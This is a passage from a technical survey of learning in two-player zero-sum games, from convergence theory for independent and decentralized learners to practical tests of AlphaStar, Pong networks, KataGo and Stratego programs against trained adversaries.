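The percentages also leave out draws, which matter for exploitability. The minimax-Q policy trained against itself scored about 1,650 goals against its challenger and conceded about 2,750, a net loss of 1,100. The Q-learning policy trained against itself scored none but conceded only 1,200, so the two policies were almost equally exploitable by net goals. The Q-learning policy trained against a random opponent was far more exploitable, with a net loss of 5,500.

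Some researchers objected to freezing the policies, since a player who keeps learning can correct a weakness once an opponent exploits it. Littman answered in 1994 that a clever opponent could teach such a player a bad policy and then exploit it, which can't happen with a frozen minimax policy.

### Why independent learners can go round in circles

In independent learning, each player scores only its own actions, as the Q-learners in the soccer experiment did. Littman warned that training two Q-learners together has no mathematical justification and that both can stop improving too early. They can also fail to converge.

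Matching pennies shows why. Each player picks heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x be the row player's probability of heads minus one half, and y the same for the column player. The row player's expected reward is 4xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. When y is positive, the row player gains by raising x. When x is positive, the column player gains by lowering y. If both adjust at once, in proportion to what they stand to gain, a round of learning is

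x ← x + h·y  and  y ← y − h·x

for some small step size h. Squaring and adding shows that each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². The players circle the equilibrium and slowly drift away from it. With h = 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 140 rounds, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

Even if the players' policies keep circling, their averages approach equilibrium when each player's regret per round goes to zero. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Suppose that in a repeated matrix game the row player's regret averages r₁ per round and the column player's averages r₂. The row player's best fixed action against the column player's average policy then earns r₁ more per round than the row player actually earned. The column player's best fixed action against the row player's average policy would hold the row player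 to r₂ less per round than it actually earned. NashConv, the total that both players could gain by switching to best responses, is therefore r₁ + r₂ for the average policies, which goes to zero as the regrets do.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that averaging policies is easy when they are tables, but that it is unclear how to average policies stored in neural networks. Markov games add another difficulty because the payoff matrix for each state includes future values, which shift as the players change their policies in other states. The players are therefore no longer repeating the same matrix game. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) cites a proof that, in the worst case, regret against an adversarial opponent in a Markov game grows exponentially with the length of the game.

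### Decentralized Q-learning

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for independent learners to converge. The players see only the state and their own rewards, and do not need to know that they have an opponent. Each player keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions in each state and an estimate v(s) for each state.

In each state, a player gives action a a probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where τ is called the temperature. If two actions score 0.5 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 gives the better one a probability of 73%, and a temperature of 0.01 makes it almost certain. The player then updates both estimates:

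q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α/π(a))·[ r + γ·v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β·[ Σ_a π(a)·q(s, a) − v(s) ]

Dividing α by the action's probability makes up for rare actions getting fewer updates. The method caps the resulting step size at 1. The second step size, β, shrinks faster than α, so the state values change more slowly than the action scores.

These two speeds address the problem that future values change during learning. While v barely changes, the players are in effect repeating one matrix game in each state, and their action scores have time to adjust to each other. The slow changes in v then serve the same purpose as Shapley's iteration. Each player keeps its own v, and the two players' values need not sum to zero, so the game they perceive may not be zero-sum at first. The proof shows that it becomes zero-sum in the limit.

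The gap between the two speeds can be modest. In one of Sayin and colleagues' examples, α is 1/c^0.9 and β is 1/c after c visits to a state, so α is only about 2.5 times β after 10,000 visits, though the ratio keeps growing.

The theorem requires both players to use the method, with suitable step sizes, and play must keep returning to every state. Sayin and colleagues give two versions of that last requirement:

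- If some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the temperature falls to a small positive level, the value estimates end up close to the true values. The remaining error is at most proportional to the final temperature.
- If every state remains reachable whatever the players do, and the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the estimates converge exactly.

Littman's soccer game fails the stronger requirement, because the state never changes if both players stand still forever. A game with a state that players can never leave fails both requirements.

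Sayin and colleagues also prove that a weighted average of each player's past policies approaches equilibrium, but they do not prove this for the players' current policies. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that the current policies may still cycle. Sayin and colleagues' theorem also gives no convergence rate, so a modeler cannot use it to work out how many matches to run.

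### How many matches learning takes

Sample complexity is the amount of play a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose every match lasts H steps, there are S states, each player has at most A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to find a pair of policies where neither player can gain more than ε by switching to another policy.

A method that estimates the whole table needs data on every joint action. For two players, the best bound for such methods reported in *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) grows with A₁ × A₂, the product of the players' action counts. With more players, this product becomes too large to be practical.

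V-learning avoids the product by storing values only for states. At each step of a match, it updates

V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·[ r + V(s′) + bonus ]

where V(s′) is the value at the following step and the bonus shrinks with the number of visits. The bonus makes unfamiliar states look attractive, as in R-Max, so the method does not need to assume that play reaches every state by itself.

To choose actions, V-learning runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for each state and step of the match. Such an algorithm chooses repeatedly among a few options and keeps its regret low even if an adversary changes the rewards every round. It can therefore handle an opponent who is learning, without seeing what the opponent does. Each player has to explore only its own actions, and Jin and colleagues prove that the number of matches needed is at most about

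H⁵·S·A / ε²

up to constants and logarithms. Halving ε takes four times as many matches. No method can do better than order H³·S·A/ε², so V-learning has the best possible dependence on states, actions and accuracy, but not on match length.

The older approach has a bound of order H³·S·A₁·A₂/ε². If two players have the same number of actions, V-learning's bound is therefore smaller only when that number exceeds H². In Littman's soccer, where each player has five actions, matches would have to last only one or two steps. V-learning is more useful with many players, for whom it finds coarse correlated equilibria with a bound of the same form.

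Later work improved the dependence on the match length H. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and its sample requirement grows with the sum of the action counts. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also improves on V-learning's dependence on H, without a simulator.

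V-learning's guarantee applies to a mixture of past policies, not to the latest ones. To play this mixture, a player draws a past match at random and then, at each step, draws one of the policies it used on earlier visits to that state. This requires storing every past policy. Jin and colleagues also give a version for two-player zero-sum games that produces one ordinary policy per player, but the players must exchange some information at the end of training.

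### Guarantees for the policies in use

A player who learns while competing for real stakes needs its current policy to be good. When the current policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, researchers call it last-iterate convergence. They usually measure it by how fast NashConv, which they call the "duality gap", shrinks with the number of rounds t.

Most recent results assume bandit feedback, meaning that a player sees the reward for the action it took but not the rewards its other actions would have earned. Researchers have now largely determined the rates for matrix games. The round counts below ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

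| What players see | Guarantee applies to | Gap shrinks like | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of every own action | Current policies | 1/t | 10 | 100 |
| Own reward and opponent's action | Current policies | 1/t^(1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Own reward | Average of past policies | 1/t^(1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Own reward | Current policies, averaged over runs | 1/t^(1/3) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
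| Own reward | Current policies, in nearly every run | 1/t^(1/4) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Fiegel and colleagues proved that players who see only their own rewards cannot beat the last two rates. Their proof uses a 2 × 2 game in which one payoff difference depends on an unknown number ε. When the column player follows its optimal policy, which is to play each action half the time, both of the row player's actions earn the same whatever ε is. The row player then learns nothing about ε, although its optimal policy depends on ε.

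If the column player is δ away from its optimal policy, ε changes the rewards by only about δ × ε, and detecting a difference that small takes about 1/(δε)² rounds. A larger δ would make ε easier to detect, but the current policies would then not be close to equilibrium. If δ and ε are both about as large as the permitted gap g, the row player needs about 1/g⁴ rounds, so the gap can shrink no faster than 1/t^(1/4). *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), by Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, gives a method that achieves this rate with high probability and extends it to extensive-form games.

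If the row player sees the opponent's actions, it can estimate each entry of the table separately, which removes the obstacle. Hait and colleagues used this to reach a rate of 1/√t, but their bound grew with the square of the number of actions d. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduced the bound to about √(d/t), the best possible rate. With 100 actions per player, this cuts the number of rounds the bound requires for a given accuracy by a factor of a million.

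A weaker aim is to keep the total gap over all rounds small while allowing occasional bad rounds. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyzes a method based on Thompson sampling. The learner draws a plausible version of the game from its current beliefs and acts as if that version were true. In matrix games with one equilibrium, the expected total gap after T rounds grows no faster than √T. If the equilibrium is deterministic, the expected total gap grows only like log T.

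In Markov games, players also have to estimate future values, and they visit some states more often than others. Cai and colleagues gave the first convergence rate for players who see only states and their own rewards, and who learn without coordination during one continuous run of play. The gap shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t^(1/9). At that rate, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes more than a billion rounds, again ignoring constants.

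In October 2026, Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* improved this rate to 1/t^(1/4). A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound for matrix games also applies here, and no guarantee that holds with high probability can have a better exponent.

Zhang's method, like decentralized Q-learning, runs at two speeds. It quickly updates a running average that estimates what each state is worth under current play. It changes the values that players use to choose actions only after every state has a new sample, and then only by a small, capped amount. A log-barrier penalty keeps every action's probability above zero, and the method relaxes this penalty more slowly when the value estimates are lagging.

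The result assumes that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below some finite limit. This condition is demanding, and Littman's soccer fails it too. The bound also grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given gap by a billion. Actual learning may be much faster than the bound guarantees.

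For games that fail the condition, Cai and colleagues proved a rate of 1/t^(1/10) for a weaker measure. This measure averages the gap over the states the players visit and assumes both players act optimally from the next step on.

### Games too large for a table

All these bounds grow with the number of states or with the time it takes to visit them, so tables of values are impractical for most video games. A learner has to estimate the values of states it has never seen from those of similar states, which is called function approximation. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025), for example, combines minimax-Q with a deep neural network.

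Without further structure, generalizing across states can take a very large number of steps. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) studies turn-based games whose states are points in a d-dimensional space. Its method, inspired by AlphaGo Zero, explores the game, improves its value estimates by tree search, and extends them to nearby states. The method needs about 1/ε^(d+4) steps to estimate the values to within ε, and the paper proves that every method needs at least about 1/ε^(d+2). With ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies this lower bound by 4,096.

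*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) reports a method for zero-sum Markov games with continuous states that needs about 1/ε² samples. That count would fall below Shah and colleagues' lower bound if both results used the same assumptions and measure of accuracy, so a modeler should check which result's assumptions a game meets.

Assuming that values are linear in known features also reduces the number of samples needed. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* showed that when each player uses its own function approximation, this number need not grow with the product of the sizes of the players' action sets. For the linear case, *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) then achieved the 1/ε² rate, with a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

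### When rewards do not add up step by step

Every method so far assumes that a player's total reward is a sum of rewards from separate steps, with or without discounting. Some goals do not have this form, such as a guard's goal of dividing her time evenly between two gates. An extra hour at the north gate helps if she has spent most of her time at the south gate, and hurts otherwise. Neither gate has a fixed reward, so she cannot use Q-learning.

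Convex Markov games cover such aims. They describe play by its occupancy measure, which records how often a player takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·Σ_k γᵏ·Pr(state s and action a at step k)

In an ordinary Markov game, the expected total reward is a linear function of how often each joint action occurs in each state. A convex Markov game allows curved functions of the players' occupancy measures, so it can reward variety or closeness to an expert's behavior. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) lists applications such as discovering new chess strategies and exploring with several robots.

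Kalogiannis and colleagues gave the first methods that provably find equilibria in the two-player zero-sum case. Since states have no separate values, each player adjusts its policy directly, in the direction that improves its overall result. This alone can lead to the same circling as in matching pennies, so they subtract a small penalty based on the maximizing player's occupancy measure. That player then has a single best response, which changes smoothly as the opponent's policy changes. In one version of the method, one player takes many learning steps for each step of the other, and in the second, the players alternate steps.

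The number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, the number of states, the sum of the action counts and 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee requires that play can start in any state and that both players keep exploring. The players also learn at different speeds. Sayin and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of coordination, because the players must agree in advance which of them will learn faster.

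## Training agents for Pong and StarCraft II and testing whether they can be beaten

Neural networks can learn games with far too many states for a table, but most of the guarantees for zero-sum Markov games do not cover agents that use them. Developers therefore have to test how strong such an agent is. The choice of test opponents matters because an agent can beat every opponent it has met and still lose to one trained specifically to beat it.

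### Two networks learn Pong

Tampuu and colleagues trained the two paddles' Deep Q-Networks at the same time for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million steps in all. Each network chose an action on every fourth frame. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million steps and then stayed there.

Each network trained on random samples from a store of past steps. Like the deck of cards in the Q-learning proof, this store goes out of date as the opponent learns.

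Early in training, the paddles missed almost every ball. By the end, they kept up long rallies and quickly put the ball back into play after each point. But the value estimates were too high. In most positions, both networks predicted a future reward of about 0.5, although the two players' true values add up to zero in a zero-sum game.

Q-learning tends to overestimate action values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. If four actions are all worth 0 and each estimate is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the highest estimate will usually be above 0. In a zero-sum game, a modeler can check for this bias by adding the two players' estimates for the same position, which should sum to zero. The bias may not harm the policy, because an error that raises all four estimates equally does not change which action looks best.

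### How the reward for scoring changes play

In these experiments, a player who misses the ball always loses 1 point and the player who scores gets ρ, so Pong is zero-sum only at ρ = 1. Two equally good players each score in half the rallies, so each gets an average reward of (ρ − 1)/2 per rally. That is 0 at ρ = 1, −0.25 at ρ = 0.5 and −1 at ρ = −1.

After a point, the player who scored has to press "fire" to relaunch the ball. When ρ is 0 or less, neither player can gain reward from a new rally, which helps explain why the trained networks never chose to serve. In tests, only random actions relaunched the ball. These made up 1% of all actions, and a quarter of them were "fire", so a relaunch took about 400 steps on average.

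At ρ = −1, where both players do better by keeping the ball in play, the networks learned to move both paddles to the top edge of the screen and pass the ball straight across. A random "up" does nothing at the edge, so fewer random actions could end the rally. The ball hit the walls less and less often as training went on. But after 50 epochs of training in the zero-sum game, it still hit a wall about once for every paddle hit, because angled shots are harder to return.

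When ρ is between −1 and 0, keeping the ball in play forever is still best for both players, but it is harder to learn. If a network predicts that the rally will end soon, scoring gives it 0.75 points more than missing at ρ = −0.25, but only 0.25 more at ρ = −0.75. Tampuu and colleagues found that long rallies appeared abruptly at about ρ = −0.75, and even there the networks did not reach the cooperative strategy in every game.

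### Testing the Pong players on new opponents

Tampuu and colleagues also trained a network against the computer player built into Pong. They then matched it against a second network, which had trained in the zero-sum game against another learner. The second network improved more slowly at first because neither learner could play yet, but after 50 epochs it won by an average of 21–2.

Both networks then played a hand-coded opponent that keeps the center of its paddle level with the ball. The opponent had four versions, which differed in how often they could change direction. All results are averages over ten games.

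| Hand-coded opponent chooses an action | Network trained against a learner | Network trained against the built-in player |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | Loses by 1.3 points | Loses |
| Every 2 frames | Wins by 4.3 points | Loses |
| Every 3 frames | Wins 21–2 | Loses |
| Every 4 frames | Wins 21–2 | Loses |

The network trained against the built-in player had learned to exploit an apparent weakness in that program, which did not help it against other opponents. Training against an opponent that also learns works better because that opponent can correct a weakness once the network starts to exploit it.

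In the first row, the better network lost narrowly to an opponent that reacts four times as often as it can, so the loss doesn't prove that the network is exploitable. The network easily beat the version with the same reaction time. Neither result measures exploitability because, unlike the challengers in Littman's soccer game, none of these opponents had learned to beat the player it faced.

### Learning StarCraft II from people first

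StarCraft II is a far larger game. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. A match lasts about ten minutes, and there are roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, reached the level of top human players in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes its training, which used a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting.

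Training began with supervised learning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. A network learned to predict the human player's next action at each moment in a game. It also received a summary of the player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings, so that one network could learn many styles of play. The resulting agents already ranked above 84% of human players.

Starting from human play solves an exploration problem. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units loses more often when it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft before it can learn to use them well. A good air strategy needs thousands of correct actions in a row, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce.

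Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept using the human data throughout reinforcement learning. They penalized agents for deviating from the imitation policy, and sometimes rewarded them for following a human player's build order. In a smaller version of the experiment, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, while the game's built-in "very easy" opponent was rated 418. Agents trained with all the human data reached 1,540.

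These extra rewards mean that the agents were not maximizing a purely zero-sum reward during training, even though the match itself is zero-sum.

### A critic that sees both sides

AlphaStar's reinforcement learning is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that predicts the result of the match. If a match goes better than the critic predicted, the method makes the actions that led there more likely. If it goes worse, it makes them less likely. The change to the policy's parameters is proportional to

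w·(G − V(s))·∇ log π(a | s)

Here V(s) is the critic's prediction and G is the return that followed. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely. If the critic predicted 0.2, the difference G − V(s) is 0.8 when the agent wins and −1.2 when it loses.

The weight w corrects for matches that an older version of the policy played. It is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, capped at 1. If the old policy took an action 20% of the time and the current one takes it 10%, the weight is 0.5.

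One version of G also keeps later mistakes from reducing the credit for earlier good moves. It uses what happens in the match as long as the agent's next action is at least as good as the critic predicted. At the first worse action, it switches to the critic's prediction. A well-timed attack that wins a battle can then still get credit, even if the agent loses the match through an unrelated blunder.

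During training, the critic also received the opponent's observations. Suppose an agent attacks a base it cannot see and wins because the base is almost empty. A critic that receives only the agent's observations might predict 0, so the attack gets the full credit of 1. A critic that also receives the opponent's observations might predict 0.9, which leaves a credit of 0.1. In a basic actor-critic method, this extra information removes much of the noise in the policy updates. It does not change the average update, because the prediction does not depend on the action the agent is about to take.

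Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of ten opponents. The agents won 82% of games on average when the critic received both players' observations, and 22% when it received only one player's. The extra information gave AlphaStar no unfair advantage in real matches, because only the policy chooses actions and the critic isn't used after training.

### The league

Self-play alone can leave an agent cycling through strategies. DeepMind's 2019 blog post on the same system, *AlphaStar*, compares three StarCraft units (the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal) to rock, paper and scissors. An agent that moves from one to the next may beat its latest opponent each time but lose the ability to beat earlier ones.

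Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions equally. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies converges to an equilibrium if each policy is an exact best response. But an agent soon beats most of its past versions nearly every time and learns little from playing them again.

Vinyals and colleagues instead trained 12 agents together in what they call a league. They periodically froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 frozen players.

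| Agents | Opponents in training | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the human-imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players that exploit them or that they have forgotten how to beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| 3 main exploiters, one per race | Current main agents, or their earlier copies if the exploiter is losing too often | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every copy |
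| 6 league exploiters, two per race | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After one copy in four, on average |

Only the main agents need to play well overall. A main exploiter may rely on a single trick that any experienced player could stop. If the trick beats the main agents, they will keep facing it until they learn a defense. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter. Resetting the exploiters to the human-imitation policy makes them search for new tricks instead of refining old ones.

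Each part of this design helped in the smaller experiments. Main agents trained by self-play alone had a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for agents trained with a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But the self-play agents beat their most difficult past version only 46% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

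### Choosing which opponents to practice against

To pick an agent's past opponents, the league uses prioritized fictitious self-play. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x_B, the chance of choosing B for the next match is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum covers all candidate opponents C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favors the opponents that A finds hardest. A larger p favors them more strongly. An opponent that A always beats gets no matches at all.

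A second weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), favors opponents at about A's own level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it because an agent that loses every match learns little.

Suppose A beats its three possible opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.5. The hardest opponent therefore gets 0.9/1.5, or 60%, of the matches.

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
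|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 20.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.4% | 58.1% |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 20.9% |

The weighting matters most when one rare strategy beats an agent that is otherwise strong. Suppose agent A wins 95% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 5% against one exploiter. If all opponents are equally likely to be chosen, the exploiter appears in 1% of matches, and A can keep a high average win rate without learning to beat it. With p = 2, the exploiter appears in 78% of matches. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation of minimax, because it trains the agent to improve its worst result instead of its average.

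### What AlphaStar's rating measured

The final agents played on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, under limits that a professional player had approved. They saw the map through a movable camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Each agent played 30 games at this stage.

The Protoss agent reached a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835. All three were in Grandmaster, the game's top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 180 were above them.

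AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Battle.net chose its opponents. These matches give a fair estimate of how it does against a typical strong player, but its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say the matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. In the DeepMind post, the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz says he "can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

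Results within the league gave some evidence that the main agents were robust. The main exploiters beat them less often as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues also counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. However, exploiters that share a starting point and a training method with their targets may also share their blind spots.

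### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

A more direct test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. In a large game, this opponent is only an approximate best reply, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. If it fails to beat the agent, a better opponent might still succeed.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, could be beaten. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they can capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses its moves by searching ahead. It plays better when it examines more positions per move, which are called visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

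Their method works as follows:

1. The adversary starts from a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query this network but cannot see its internal weights.
4. It begins with early, weak versions of KataGo, and moves on to stronger versions and deeper search as it starts to win.

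The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

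If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and the players take each color equally often, then Go is worth 0 to each side. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of its games against an adversary, for an average of 0.027 − 0.973, or −0.946. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. It must therefore be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo rather than playing better Go overall. Its wins alone would not show this, because it was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo, which might have been enough to make it a stronger player. Testing an adversary against weaker players is a useful check in any experiment of this kind.

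KataGo's flaw was that it misjudged positions its own games rarely reached. In self-play both sides have the same weakness, so neither learns to attack it. The flaw has nothing to do with randomness, because Go has no hidden information and the players alternate, so some deterministic policy is optimal. One of Wang's coauthors, an experienced Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

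### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The existing adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, still using a version of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's defense and two others by training new adversaries against each. In one of the other two, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The last defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

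| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row shows an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other rows show variations on the ring. People easily recognize these variations, but the networks did not generalize from one to the next.

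The nine-round defense is similar to training AlphaStar with main exploiters. The final defender could beat every attacker from earlier rounds, so it would look robust if tested only against them. The 81% in the table comes from a separate adversary that used less than 5% of the defender's compute. An agent's record against exploiters from its own training is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against new ones.

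The defenses did increase the compute needed for attacks. That same adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, so a win rate means little unless the amount of search is also reported. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against many more kinds of attack might eventually work, but the bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much compute in the nine-round experiment as learning to defend against them.

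In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced an adversary program's attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. The earlier defenses also did well against known adversaries, so training a new adversary against the mixed network is the harder test.

Developers can look for flaws with less computation by searching for situations that an agent handles badly, instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which works with any type of agent. But a situation counts toward exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about, which developers would still need to check.

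### Simpler training since 2025

AlphaStar's league suggested that training agents for difficult zero-sum games requires a carefully chosen population of opponents, but newer results suggest otherwise. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. These games have millions of distinct situations but are small enough that researchers can compute the best possible opponent exactly.

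Over 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play and other game-theoretic algorithms did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability, the average amount the best possible opponent would win if it played each side half the time. This equals half of NashConv. They argue that win rates between programs are a poor substitute, because program A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

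Ordinary self-play worked in these tests because the methods also reward some randomness and limit the size of each update. The matching-pennies example shows why this helps. There, two learners circle the equilibrium and drift outward, because each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². Now add a pull of strength c back toward playing each side half the time:

x ← x + h·(y − c·x)  and  y ← y − h·(x + c·y)

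Each round now multiplies x² + y² by (1 − hc)² + h².

| Step size h | Pull c | Multiplier per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 | Drifts outward |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.990 | Moves inward |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.008 | Drifts outward |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | Moves inward slowly |

In matching pennies, the pull toward uniformly random play leads to the equilibrium. In most games, though, the best policy is not uniformly random, so a constant pull would keep the players away from it. The pull therefore has to weaken during training, and the steps then have to shrink too, as the third row shows.

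### Superhuman play at Stratego and Generals.io

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) applied this principle to Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. More than 10³³ arrangements are possible, far too many for methods such as ReBeL that track a probability for every private hand. Their program, Ataraxos, learned by self-play, starting with strong regularization and large updates and reducing both over time.

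During a match, Ataraxos uses a second network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates possible continuations and makes one more small update to its policy for the current move. A term in the update keeps the new policy close to the trained one. Without that term, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. The search had exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that other opponents do not share, much as the weaker Pong network had exploited quirks of the built-in player.

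Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Sokota and colleagues designed the match to give him a chance to find weaknesses. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks and paid him extra for each win or draw.

DeepNash, an earlier DeepMind program, faced an easier test. It won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents were well below the top level and did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. DeepNash later won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship. Training it cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos.

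A few losses do not show that a program is exploitable. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepNash, notes that even an exact equilibrium policy might lose some games to weak programs. In a game with hidden information, a reckless gamble sometimes succeeds.

Niemeijer's series is much better evidence about exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, but 20 games against one person can still miss a flaw. People used KataGo for about three years before the first known exploitation of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found. A trained adversary can play far more games than any person and can try strategies that a good player would dismiss as absurd.

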